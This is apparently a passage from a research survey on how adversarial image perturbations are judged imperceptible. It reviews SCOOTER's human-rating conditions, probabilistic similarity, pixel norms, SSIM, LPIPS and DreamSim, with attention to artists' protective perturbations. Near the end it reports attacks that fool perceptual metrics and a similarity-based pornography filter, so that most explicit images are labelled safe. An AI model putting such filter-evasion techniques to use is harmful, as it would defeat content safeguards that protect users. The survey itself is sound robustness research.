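The green wall doesn't look suspicious because walls come in many colours. In *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing altered images on people, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) describe classifier attacks that exploit this. The attacks recolour regions such as walls, but not skin or sky, which have few plausible colours.

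The one-pixel shift shows that a budget may have little to do with any of the four meanings. Borji (2022) points out in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* that people can hardly see a slight shift, yet it can produce a large numerical distance. Where a black pixel borders a white one, the shift changes a colour value by the full 255 steps, about 32 times what a budget of 8/255 allows.

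Even an indistinguishable copy can look suspicious if the original does. If an unedited old photograph looks doctored because of its strange lighting, a perfect copy will too.

For protected images, the ripples matter most, because some artists would accept them but a painter known for flat, even colour might not. Tests on the public cannot show whether a particular artist would accept them.

### SCOOTER's three conditions

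Fazlija and colleagues wrote their definition for attacks on classifiers that do not limit how far pixels may change, so they could not use a budget as the similarity condition and had to refer to people directly. Let $P_H(y|x)$ be the share of people who give image $x$ the label $y$, and let $R_H(x)$ be a person's rating of how real or modified $x$ looks. The clean image $x$ comes from a source distribution $\mathcal{X}$, has exactly one correct label, and the classifier $f$ gets it right. An altered version $x'$ is then an adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

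1. Semantic preservation: $\arg\max_y P_H(y|x) = \arg\max_y P_H(y|x')$.
2. Attack success: $f(x') \neq \arg\max_y P_H(y|x')$.
3. Δ-imperceptibility: $\big|\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]\big| \le \Delta$ for $x \sim \mathcal{X}$.

Semantic preservation is a version of "same content" that requires only that the label most people choose stay the same. If all 100 people call the clean image a lizard, and after the change 51 call it a lizard and 49 a frog, the changed image passes. The ambiguous house numbers in the experiments of Kos and colleagues could pass in the same way.

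An attack succeeds only if the classifier's label differs from the label that people give the *altered* image. If the change has turned a 3 into a 5, a classifier that answers "5" is right. The classifier $f$ must also label the clean image correctly, so that an attacker can't leave a misclassified image unchanged and claim success. There must be only one correct label, because otherwise the attacker could steer the classifier to a second label that is also true.

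Δ-imperceptibility is a version of "unsuspicious". People see one image at a time and rate it from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and the average for altered images may differ from the average for real ones by at most $\Delta$. Fazlija and colleagues set $\Delta$ at 0.2, and none of the six published attacks they tested stayed within it. They based the value on how much the average for real images varied when they simulated many smaller groups of participants. It therefore reflects noise in the ratings, and the amount of suspicion an attacker or an artist can tolerate may be more or less than 0.2.

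In practice they compare averages over all the images that an attack produces, which can hide a few bad ones. Suppose that real images average 0.9, and that 95% of the altered images also score 0.9 while the other 5% score −2. The altered images then average 0.755, which is within 0.2 of the real ones, even though one in twenty is an obvious fake. An artist who wants to publish a particular painting needs to know how real that painting will look. Because the condition uses an absolute value, it also rejects images that look too real. If an attack cleaned up dull photographs so well that people rated them 0.3 points *more* real than the originals, its images would fail.

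The definition includes neither "indistinguishable" nor "acceptable", so the green wall can be a valid adversarial example. This makes sense for an attacker whose victims never see the original, but less sense for an artist, who has the original and cares about the difference.

### Why the comparison is with the source distribution

Fazlija and colleagues compare altered images with the collection that the clean images came from, rather than requiring them to look like good photographs. Their clean images come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, many of them old, with low resolution, uneven lighting and other flaws that people today may find odd. Participants gave these real photographs an average realism score of only about 0.6 to 1.0 on a scale that goes up to 2, so the clean images would also fail if the standard were a perfect score. When the standard is the source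 collection, an altered image can have the same flaws as the other images in it and still meet the standard.

The choice also makes the definition usable for pictures that were never meant to look real, such as cartoons or objects in virtual reality. Paintings clearly belong with these, but someone has to specify which paintings make up $\mathcal{X}$. Faint ripples that may pass as canvas texture among oil paintings in general may stand out among the works of one artist who paints smooth digital skies. For a protected image, the artist's own published work seems the better choice, since regular viewers will compare the image with it.

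### The conditions for a generative model

Δ-imperceptibility carries over to generators unchanged because the model $f$ does not appear in it. Attack success needs more work. An autoencoder returns one picture, $G(x')$, so if the pictures have classes we can ask an oracle to label the output:

$$\text{ORACLE}(G(x')) \neq \arg\max_y P_H(y|x').$$

Unlike the 2017 definition by Kos and colleagues, this condition excludes perturbed images that already look like the target to people.

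For textual inversion, DreamBooth and image-to-image editing, the condition has to change more. The table compares its terms with those of the failure condition from the previous section, where $F_{A,\phi}(x)$ is the probability that pipeline $A$ fails to reproduce feature $\phi$ from $x$.

| Classifier | Generator |
|---|---|
| the label $f(x')$ | many random pictures that $A$ makes from $x'$ |
| the label most people give $x'$ | the feature $\phi$ that people see in $x'$, such as a style |
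| $\neq$ | the probability of failure rises by at least $\tau$ |
| $f$ is right about $x$ | $F_{A,\phi}(x)$ is small |
| the fixed list of possible labels | no counterpart |
| the single correct answer | no counterpart |

The missing list of labels causes trouble for semantic preservation too. If people label paintings by what they show, a painting that keeps its harbour and loses its brushwork has kept its label. A generator that learns the new brushwork has then made no mistake, since it has learned what is in the file, and what has failed is the perturbation, which changed the artist's style in public. So semantic preservation must concern the same feature as the failure condition. For style, one could show people other works by several artists and ask which of them painted $x$ or $x'$. Let $M_\phi(x)$ be the share who choose the right artist. Semantic preservation then becomes

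$$M_\phi(x) - M_\phi(x') \le \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a small tolerance. This only works if people can recognise the artist from the clean painting, so $M_\phi(x)$ has to be well above the rate for guessing.

### A probability distribution instead of a distance

All of this requires asking people, which is slow, and a program that searches for a perturbation cannot stop to ask them at each step. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, looked for something that a program can use but that comes closer to meaning than a distance does. They treat an adversarial example for a classifier as a random draw from a product of two distributions:

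$$p_{\text{adv}}(x'|x, y_{\text{tgt}}) \;\propto\; p_{\text{vic}}(x'|y_{\text{tgt}})\; p_{\text{dis}}(x'|x).$$

The first factor, $p_{\text{vic}}$, is high for images that the classifier assigns to the target class $y_{\text{tgt}}$. The second, $p_{\text{dis}}$, is high for images similar to the clean image. The images most likely to be drawn score high on both factors.

The ordinary search for a small perturbation is a special case. If the attacker penalises the squared $L_2$ distance, then

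$$p_{\text{dis}}(x'|x) \propto \exp\!\big(-c\,\|x'-x\|_2^2\big),$$

which is a normal distribution centred on the clean image, with a variance of $1/(2c)$ for each colour value. So anyone who uses this distance is in effect assuming that the images with the same meaning as $x$ are copies of $x$ with independent random noise on every pixel. Under that assumption, a slightly grainy 3 is a likely variant of a 3, and a 3 moved a few pixels to the left is a very unlikely one. In the same way, a fixed budget corresponds to a distribution that treats every image within $\varepsilon$ as equally good and every other image as impossible.

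Defining similarity as a distribution lets one choose a better distribution, and Zhang and colleagues tried two. For handwritten digits, they made many shifted, rotated and distorted copies of the clean image, using transformations they "subjectively believe" keep its meaning, and trained a generative model on the copies. For photographs, they took a diffusion model already trained on many images and trained it further on the single clean image, expecting it to produce natural variations of that image.

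They asked five people to classify the digits, after tuning every method so that about 90% of its images kept their digit. The people recognised the original digit in 92.6% of the new method's images and 88.4% of those from the many-step attack of Mądry and colleagues. Against a classifier trained to resist such attacks, the new method had a success rate of 100%, compared with 25.3% for the many-step attack. The 100% is less impressive because the new method discards draws that do not fool the classifier. The classifier had also learned to resist added noise, whereas the new method was allowed to bend and move the digit.

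For photographs, people saw the clean and altered images together and had to pick the one that a computer had modified. If they could not tell, they would be wrong half the time. They were wrong in 31.2% of cases at the weakest attack setting and 25.4% at the strongest. Zhang and colleagues describe the changes as minimally detectable, which is true compared with a recolouring attack called NCF, where people were wrong in only 2.6% of cases. But people still picked the altered image more than two-thirds of the time. The test also doesn't measure whether the two images look the same, because someone can see that a wall is cream in one picture and green in the other and still have to guess which picture was modified.

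This kind of distribution is better for making similar images than for checking whether a given image is similar. Pope and colleagues showed with attacks on flow models that a perturbation can make an image extremely improbable while leaving it looking normal. A rule that accepts only images with a high $p_{\text{dis}}$ could therefore reject an image that people would accept as the same.

### Who decides what belongs in the distribution

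In the 2023 paper, the researchers decided what counted as looking the same by choosing the transformations. *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) lets the user decide. It replaces the single clean image with a concept, such as one particular corgi, which the user specifies by supplying either a generative model or a set of pictures. The attack may then produce the corgi in a new pose, in front of a new background or from another angle.

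The researchers again acted as the users in the experiments, with help from other models. They started with five or six pictures of each of 26 objects and animals, used GPT-4o to write varied prompts, and generated 30 more pictures of each with Stable Diffusion XL. The definition of "the same corgi" therefore depended partly on the settings in GPT-4o's prompts.

Five people then judged whether each adversarial image showed the "same item" as the original. The answer was yes for 97% of the concept-based images when the final image was selected by the more cautious of two methods, and for 19% of the images from NCF, which leaves the object in place and changes its colours. These figures depend on the written instructions, which told people to answer "no" if a clear difference in colour affected recognition and "yes" if the item had gained or lost accessories, and did not mention the background.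 Different instructions, such as those from a film editor who needs the same shot in different colours, could easily have reversed the ranking.

A looser definition of sameness makes the attack easier, because when $p_{\text{dis}}$ covers more images, more of them are likely to fool the classifier. The probabilistic attack made a standard classifier return the chosen wrong label in 59% of cases with a single clean image and in 98% with a whole concept. Success rates from papers that define sameness differently are therefore not comparable, even if the models and targets are identical.

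Whether the looser idea is legitimate depends on what the image is for. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone advertising a banned firearm on a trading site. The seller needs buyers to recognise the exact model but does not care about the background, so any picture that clearly shows the model will do. An artist could not use this method to protect a painting of a harbour, because a picture of the same harbour from another angle is a different painting.

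Letting the user supply the set could, however, be useful to an artist. A program could show the artist many copies of a few paintings, altered with ripples, grain, slight shifts or changes in colour, and ask which ones the artist would publish. A distribution fitted to the accepted copies would directly describe what the artist finds acceptable, which neither $\varepsilon$ nor SCOOTER's definition does. Different artists would get different distributions, so the same perturbation could meet the similarity condition for one artist but not another.

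### Small changes that alter what people see

The green wall and the one-pixel shift show that a large numerical change can leave an image looking much the same. The opposite also happens. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), an image of a handwritten 3 turns into a 5 after a change to only 20 pixels, and some classifiers still answer "3". Tramèr and colleagues call this an invariance adversarial example. It satisfies

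$$f(x') = f(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x') \neq \mathcal{O}(x), \qquad \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ is an oracle that gives the label people would give, and $x'$ must still be a recognisable digit. This reverses the ordinary case, because the true answer changes and the model's stays the same.

To find such images, a program searched digits of other classes, rotated and moved each one slightly, and picked the one closest to the clean image. It then copied part or all of the difference into the clean image. One researcher also made some by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with ordinary digits, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

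| Change allowed | Made by | New label |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0% |
| a small number of pixels (26 on average in successful cases) | program | 55% |
| every pixel, by up to 0.3 of the range | program | 21% |
| every pixel, by up to 0.3 of the range | hand | 26% |
| every pixel, by up to 0.4 of the range | program | 37% |
| every pixel, by up to 0.4 of the range | hand | 88% |

One classifier came with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test digits, it would keep the original label under any change of up to 0.4. The proof is correct, but the classifier agreed with people on only about 60% of the program's images and 12% of the handmade ones, because it kept giving the original label to images that people now labeled differently.

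The change of 0.4 to digits is 102 steps out of 255, far more than any budget for protected images, but Tramèr and colleagues also cite smaller changes to photographs. A pattern of 16 steps made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and changes of 25 steps reliably misled people on small, low-resolution pictures. M-Attack uses a budget of 16 steps against vision-language models. Random noise of that size does not change what a picture shows, but perturbations found by a search are not random, so a budget's safety has to be tested with the perturbations that people will actually use.

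Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect measure of distance between images would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Under such a measure, every image would be closer to all images with the same true label than to any image with a different one. A program could then label every new image correctly by storing one labelled example of each class and copying the label of the nearest example. With the corresponding distance for style, it could identify the painter of every picture. An approximate measure may still be useful, but nobody can expect a threshold on it to separate "same" from "different" in every case.

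Invariance also affects the failure condition. Suppose a perturbation turns a 3 into a 5 in people's eyes and the autoencoder still returns a 3. Comparing the output for $x'$ with the output for $x$ would miss this error, because both are 3s. To detect it, we have to compare the output with what people see in $x'$. This is probably not an adversarial example in the sense artists need, since the public no longer sees the original picture, but such errors could become more common if developers train encoders to ignore protective perturbations. In the digit experiments, an undefended classifier agreed with people on 51% of the successful images with changes of up to 0.4, while one classifier built to resist perturbations agreed on only 8%.

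### Perturbations that sway people as well

So far, people have been the fixed standard for judging the model. A 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues casts some doubt on this. As Borji describes it, they computed perturbations that fooled several machine learning models and showed the images to people for a limited time. The perturbations were visible but did not change the true class, yet they misled some of the people too. In one picture, the perturbation makes a cat look like a dog.

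Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the definition of an adversarial example should not require the change to be imperceptible. If it did, there could be no adversarial examples for people, because anything that changes a person's answer has changed what that person perceives.

Borji cautions that the effect was statistically significant but small, and that visible perturbations make it less surprising, since one could presumably enlarge any perturbation until people make the desired mistake. Borji adds that further controls would be needed to check whether ordinary distortions such as blur have the same effect. Later studies also disagreed about how similarly people and networks interpret such images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still assume that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people.

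Their own measurements suggest that people and networks disagree about far more than perturbed photographs. Images of 32 by 32 pixels have 3,072 colour values, so they can vary in 3,072 independent directions. The images that an ordinary network confidently calls a cat vary in about 3,060 of these directions, and many of them look like noise to people. Photographs of cats vary in about 20. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because people also recognise cats in drawings, tinted prints and noisy copies. But both findings could be true even if the gap were much smaller, because a network could make many mistakes that no person would make while a few perturbations still shifted its judgements and people's in the same way.

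If people can be swayed, semantic preservation is too coarse a test. A perturbation that lowers the share of people who see a cat from 95% to 70% leaves the most common label unchanged. The experiment also suggests that the answer depends on how long people look. Both points can go into the condition if we compare all the answers, and not only the most common one, under stated viewing conditions $v$:

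$$\max_y \big|P_H(y|x',v) - P_H(y|x,v)\big| \le \eta .$$

An image could meet this condition for someone who studies it on a large screen but not for someone who scrolls past it on a phone. The reverse could happen if the perturbation is a faint texture that only a patient viewer notices.

For protected images, the risk is greatest with methods that aim at a particular target. Glaze moves the features of a painting towards those of another style. If viewers also became slightly more likely to see that other style, part of the model's apparent mistake would be a change that people see too, and the protection would alter how people see the style it is supposed to protect. Researchers could check this by asking people which of the two styles a painting is closer to, once with the perturbation and once with equally visible random noise. If only the perturbation shifts their answers towards the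 target style, the cause is its pattern and not a general loss of quality.

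## Computed measures of visual similarity

Asking people to judge similarity at every step of a search for a perturbation would be very slow, so researchers compute a number from the two files instead, usually a pixel norm. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used norms. Of those 27, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, half used norms because other papers did, and the rest gave no reason.

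### Norms and PSNR

Suppose an image has $n$ colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. The two common norms of a perturbation are

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| .$$

PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) restates the $L_2$ distance in decibels, and a higher value means that the images are more alike:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{n}.$$

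Dividing by $n$ makes PSNR, unlike $L_2$, comparable between images of different sizes. For images of the same size, the two always give the same ranking.

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. If every value changes by 8 steps out of 255, the $L_2$ distance is $(8/255)\sqrt{786{,}432} \approx 27.8$ and the PSNR is $20\log_{10}(255/8) \approx 30.1$ dB. Neither calculation uses the sign or position of any change. Raising every value by 8 makes the picture slightly brighter, while randomly raising some values by 8 and lowering the rest by 8 covers it in speckle. Both norms and the PSNR are the same for the two pictures, although in a clear sky the speckle would be much easier to see than the brightening.

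Turning a black square of 16 by 16 pixels white also gives an $L_2$ distance of 27.7 and a PSNR of 30.1 dB. The largest-change norm distinguishes the two changes, with a value of 255 steps for the square and 8 for the speckle, but it does not depend on how many values change. Sen and colleagues let people alter the red value of a single pixel by up to 128 steps, 16 times a budget of 8/255, and many of them never noticed a difference.

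### SSIM and CIEDE2000

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the two images in small windows. In each window it uses the means $\mu$, the standard deviations $\sigma$ and the covariance $\sigma_{xx'}$ of the colour values:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_{x'}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+C_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{xx'}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_{x'}+C_3}.$$

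The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images one small window at a time. For each window, it multiplies three factors that compare brightness, contrast and pattern. Each factor includes a constant to prevent division by zero. For pixel values from 0 to 255, the constants are usually about 6.5, 58.5 and 29.3. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

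If every value in a flat grey image is 120, brightening it by 8 lowers only SSIM's brightness factor, to 0.998. Speckle leaves the mean at about 120 but raises the variance from 0 to 64, so the contrast factor falls to $58.5/(64+58.5) \approx 0.48$. SSIM can separate the two changes because it treats a shift in the average differently from a change in the variation around it. In a textured window with a variance of 1,600, the same speckle lowers SSIM only to about 0.98. This fits the common experience that grain is harder to see in foliage than in a clear sky.

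The score also depends on how the program handles colour. The figure of 0.48 applies when the red, green and blue values of a pixel move up or down together. If they move independently, a program that first converts the picture to grey gets about 0.67, because the changes partly cancel. Such a program also can't detect a change of colour that does not alter the grey version, such as red berries turning an equally light green.

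CIEDE2000 is a formula for the difference between two colours. It describes each colour by its lightness $L'$, its chroma $C'$ (how far it is from grey) and its hue $H'$:

$$\Delta E_{00} = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L'}{k_L S_L}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta C'}{k_C S_C}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta H'}{k_H S_H}\right)^2 + R_T\,\frac{\Delta C'}{k_C S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H'}{k_H S_H}} .$$

The $S$ factors reflect that people can tell some colours apart more easily than others. For example, $S_C = 1 + 0.045\,\bar{C}'$, where $\bar{C}'$ is the average chroma of the two colours, so a change in chroma counts for less between vivid colours than between greys. $R_T$ is a correction that matters mainly for blues, and the $k$ factors are normally 1. A difference of around 1 is barely visible between two large plain patches side by side.

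To compare whole images, a program usually averages $\Delta E_{00}$ over the pixels. The average ignores where the changes are, much as $L_2$ does. The table gives the results for the flat grey image at 512 by 512 pixels, with speckle that moves the three colours together.

| Measure | Even brightening | Speckle |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| $L_2$ | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| PSNR | 30.1 dB | 30.1 dB |
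| Average CIEDE2000 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| SSIM | 0.998 | 0.48 |

### LPIPS and DreamSim

LPIPS compares the responses that two images produce inside a network trained to classify pictures. At each position in each layer, the network outputs a list of numbers, one per channel. The program scales every such list to length 1, which gives $\hat g_l(x)$ for layer $l$, and adjusts for the layer's width $w_l$ and height $h_l$. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used this version:

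$$\phi(x) = \left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1 h_1}},\, \dots,\, \frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_L h_L}}\right), \qquad \text{LPIPS}(x,x') = \|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2 .$$

This measure is the $L_2$ distance between network responses instead of colour values. The original 2018 version multiplies each channel by a weight learned from human judgements and leaves out the square root, so a limit of 0.05 allows different changes in the two versions.

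LPIPS can separate brightening from speckle because many units in the early layers respond to differences between neighbouring pixels. For example, a unit that subtracts the pixel on its left from the pixel on its right outputs 0 on flat grey, both before and after an even brightening, but speckle can make it output 16 or −16. The scaling probably helps too, because the original responses in a flat area are weak and a little speckle changes their proportions a lot. The gap between the two scores depends on the network.

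DreamSim uses larger networks. According to Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, it joins the features from two versions of CLIP and from DINO, a network that learned from images without labels. If $\phi(x)$ is the joined list, the distance is

$$\text{DreamSim}(x,x') = 1 - \frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')}{\|\phi(x)\|_2\,\|\phi(x')\|_2},$$

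which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. Its developers then adjusted the networks on NIGHTS, a collection of human judgements about which of two pictures is more like a third. NIGHTS concentrates on properties such as pose, perspective, the colour of the foreground, object shape and the number of items. Such judgements contain little information about faint ripples in a painted sky, so a low DreamSim distance is weak evidence that a fine pattern is invisible.

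Nearly all these measures are unreliable for small movements. In *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024) measured how far a photograph can shift, turn or grow before people notice. For each measure, they then looked for the movement that gets the same score as a just visible distortion of another kind. The table gives these thresholds for photographs from ImageNet. RMSE is the square root of the MSE, so it ranks images of one size exactly as $L_2$ does.

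| Movement | People | RMSE | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift, in degrees of visual angle | 0.23 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.05 |
| Rotation, in degrees | 3.6 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Enlargement | 3% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

A one-degree rotation is well below what people notice, but by any of these measures it counts as a visible change. But the mismatch depends on the pictures. On handwritten digits, the rotation thresholds for SSIM and LPIPS were 2.9 and 3.7 degrees, close to the human value. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tested six measures, and none matched human perception on every kind of change.

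### Asking people to find the threshold

Sen and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Sharif, Bauer and Reiter perturbed thumbnails of digits and objects so that different versions were the same distance from the original, measured by $L_2$, the largest change to any pixel or the number of changed pixels. People sometimes assigned versions at the same distance to different categories. This counts against the three norms as measures of visual similarity, but the test is coarse, because people notice changes much smaller than those that alter the category they choose.

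Sen and colleagues therefore looked for the just noticeable difference, the point at which people first notice a change. They recruited 68 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks. Each participant saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation one step at a time. Participants could step back to check, and submitted the image as soon as it looked different from the original.

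The design allowed a test of every pixel norm at once. In eight of the ten kinds of perturbation, the program selected $s$ colour values and moved each one $a$ steps towards the middle of the range. Such a change has $p$-norm $a\,s^{1/p}$. If people judged by any of these norms, two perturbations of the same picture with equal $s$ would become noticeable at the same $a$, and one that changed more values would become noticeable at a smaller $a$.

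| Picture | What changes | Values changed | Median steps when noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | scattered red values | 288 | 62 |
| Cat | red values around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
| Panda | scattered red values | 288 | 57.5 |
| Panda | all three colours of scattered pixels | 288 | 31 |
| Panda | a central square | 30,603 | 6 |
| Panda | the whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 |

People noticed changes around the cat's eyes much sooner than scattered ones. They also noticed the square on the panda sooner than a change to the whole picture, perhaps because the square's edge stands out against the black and white fur. All these differences were statistically significant, so no pixel norm can be exactly right.

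Perturbations made by attacks were visible at small sizes. For the fast gradient sign method on the panda, the median total change when people noticed was 1,068,581 steps, or about 4 steps per colour value. For the many-step attack on the macaw, the median $L_2$ distance corresponds to a typical change of 2 steps. Both are well below the common budget of 8 steps (8/255), so that budget is not a safe limit under all conditions. However, not everyone would necessarily notice such perturbations on a web page, because stepping back and forth between two versions makes differences easy to spot.

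The same data were also evidence against three other measures. Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one picture's distribution of colour values into the other's. People tolerated a far larger distance when the whole cat picture changed than when a small rectangle did. SSIM values differed significantly among panda images that were all just noticeably different from the original. So did the distance between features from the last hidden layer of Inception V3, a large image classifier. For the macaw, the median feature distance was 1.8 when scattered red values changed and 13.6 for the many-step attack.

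Sen and colleagues also asked which measure comes closest, and chose the 3-norm. They divided each distance by the distance between the original and a black image, and preferred the measure whose results varied least. This criterion favours some measures because of how they scale distances. Squaring a distance, for example, makes small ratios smaller and closer together without changing which images count as equally far away. Ratios of 0.1 and 0.2 differ by 0.1, while their squares differ by 0.03. The ranking of the measures is therefore less secure than the finding that none of them fits exactly.

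### Ratings and rankings

A measure that fails an exact test can still be useful for ranking images. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) tested fifteen measures of image fidelity and three norms for this use. They applied six attacks at five strengths to 12 photographs, which gave 360 perturbed images. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 people saw each one next to its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The table shows how well some of the measures agreed with the average ratings, where values near 1 are best. The researchers fitted a curve to each measure's scores before calculating the ordinary correlation.

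| Measure | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAD (most apparent distortion) | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| $L_2$ | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| Number of changed pixels | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| Largest change | 0.517 | 0.645 |

MAD, the best of these measures, combines one calculation for faint distortions with another for obvious ones. Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable and that fidelity measures are a solid substitute. Their results support this conclusion for the largest-change norm, which did worst of all, but not for $L_2$, which ranks the images better than SSIM does. PSNR has the same rank correlation as $L_2$, as it must when all the images are the same size. Its ordinary correlation is higher only because the fitted curve suits a logarithmic scale better.

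The values are also high partly because the images ranged from apparently untouched to severely damaged. A measure can do well on such a set by separating faint damage from heavy damage, even if it is poor at separating invisible damage from barely visible damage. The second distinction matters more for protected images.

Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, had people choose between images instead of rating them. They showed 20 students and researchers ten small pictures of traffic signs and objects, each with up to 20 altered versions, and asked for the five versions closest to the original. They compared these selections with the five closest by the $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes. A participant's selection differed from the group's average selection by 0.73 choices, while the $L_1$ selection differed from it by 1.18.

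So $L_1$ agreed with the group less than a typical member did. But the gap was about half a choice out of five, and the experiment covered only ten pictures. A random selection of five of the 20 versions would differ from the average selection by 3.75 choices, so $L_1$ did much better than chance.

### Why network features failed one test and passed another

Laidlaw and colleagues obtained the most favourable result for LPIPS. They showed Mechanical Turk workers a photograph and a perturbed version of it in random order, each for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between. The workers then said whether the two images were the same or different. The perturbed versions came from seven attacks, each at three strengths. Five attacks changed colour values under a norm, shifted pixels, recoloured the picture or altered its JPEG compression. The other two searched for perturbations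 within an LPIPS limit. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. As a check, some pairs were identical, and workers called only 4.1% of those different.

For each attack and strength, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the share of "different" answers with the average LPIPS distance. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet. SSIM and $L_2$ matched people's answers less closely. Even a network with random weights matched them better than $L_2$ did.

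The poor result for $L_2$ here is consistent with its good rank correlation in the study by Fezza and colleagues. All six attacks in that study add a pattern to the colour values, so their images differ mainly in the pattern's strength. Laidlaw and colleagues also included attacks that move or recolour parts of the picture, which can produce a large $L_2$ distance without being more visible than a faint pattern.

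LPIPS can match people's judgments, which seems to conflict with Sen and colleagues' finding that network features did not. Several differences between the two studies help explain the different results.

Sen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer, which summarises a picture in 2,048 numbers for classification and loses much of the fine detail. LPIPS also uses the early layers, which respond to edges and texture, and it scales the responses at every position.

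They had also computed their attacks against Inception V3, the network they then used to measure distance. To make a network give the wrong label, an attack has to change the features the network uses to choose the label. That is probably why the macaw's distance was over seven times larger for the attack than for scattered red values, even though people found both just noticeable. Laidlaw and colleagues measured distance with AlexNet but made their images with attacks on other classifiers.

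The two studies also tested different claims. Sen and colleagues asked whether every just noticeable change to a picture has the same distance, which one clear exception is enough to refute. Laidlaw and colleagues asked whether attacks with a higher average LPIPS are more visible on average. They calculated their correlation from 21 averages, one for each combination of attack and strength, and averaging removes the differences between individual images. Suppose one attack produces images with distances of 0.2 and 0.4, and people notice only the change at 0.2. The attack's average could still lie exactly on the fitted line.

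So LPIPS may be good at comparing attacks but much worse at judging a single painting. Sen and colleagues published their data, so it would be easy to compute LPIPS for images that individual people found just noticeably different.

### When the search uses the measure

LPIPS and DreamSim are neural networks, and adversarial examples exist because neural networks make mistakes that people do not, so it is somewhat circular to use one network to certify that a perturbation against another is invisible. The objection is strongest when the measure also constrains the search for the perturbation, as LPIPS does in Glaze. Even if the measure is wrong about only one in a thousand random images, a search that benefits from such errors can reliably find them.

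The mathematics of one attack by Laidlaw and colleagues shows how this happens. At each step, the attack looks for the small change $\delta$ that raises the classifier's loss most while moving the features $\phi$ by at most a fixed amount. If $J$ describes how $\phi$ changes with each colour value and $g$ is the gradient of the loss, the best step is proportional to

$$(J^{\top}J)^{-1} g .$$

The inverse makes the step largest in the directions to which $\phi$ responds least. Suppose two patterns would harm the classifier equally, but $\phi$ responds a tenth as strongly to the first as to the second. The attack then uses 100 times as much of the first pattern. This is right if people also find the first pattern harder to see, but if they see both equally well, the change to the image will be more visible than its LPIPS distance suggests.

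The experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues is some evidence that the errors need not be severe. Two of the seven attacks were constrained by an LPIPS limit, and the correlation across all seven was still 0.94. But those two attacks contributed only six of the 21 averages, and they targeted classifiers. Protecting a painting from a generator involves a different loss and may favour different patterns.

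### Fooling the measures

Croce and colleagues attacked the measures directly, using tests in which people had chosen which of two pictures was more similar to a reference picture. A measure agrees with people if it gives the smaller distance to the picture they chose. On NIGHTS, DreamSim agreed with people in 96.2% of cases, but in only 0.5% after a perturbation of at most 4/255 to the reference picture. Guessing would give 50%, so the attack reversed nearly all of DreamSim's rankings.

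This shows that DreamSim can give a large distance between images when people see almost no change. The circularity objection depends on the opposite error, a small distance between pictures that look different. Croce and colleagues also found this error. They started with a plain grey image and changed it until its CLIP features matched those of a photograph. The result looked like noise, but by this measure it was close to the photograph.

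They also tested similarity measures for detecting pornographic images. A program compared each image with labelled examples and copied the label of the closest one. With DreamSim, it labelled 95.6% of the pornographic images correctly. An attacker then perturbed these images by up to 8/255 to move their features towards those of harmless pictures, and the program labelled 5.4% correctly and 84.0% as safe. The attacker did not know which examples the program would use for comparison.

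### Measures that are harder to fool

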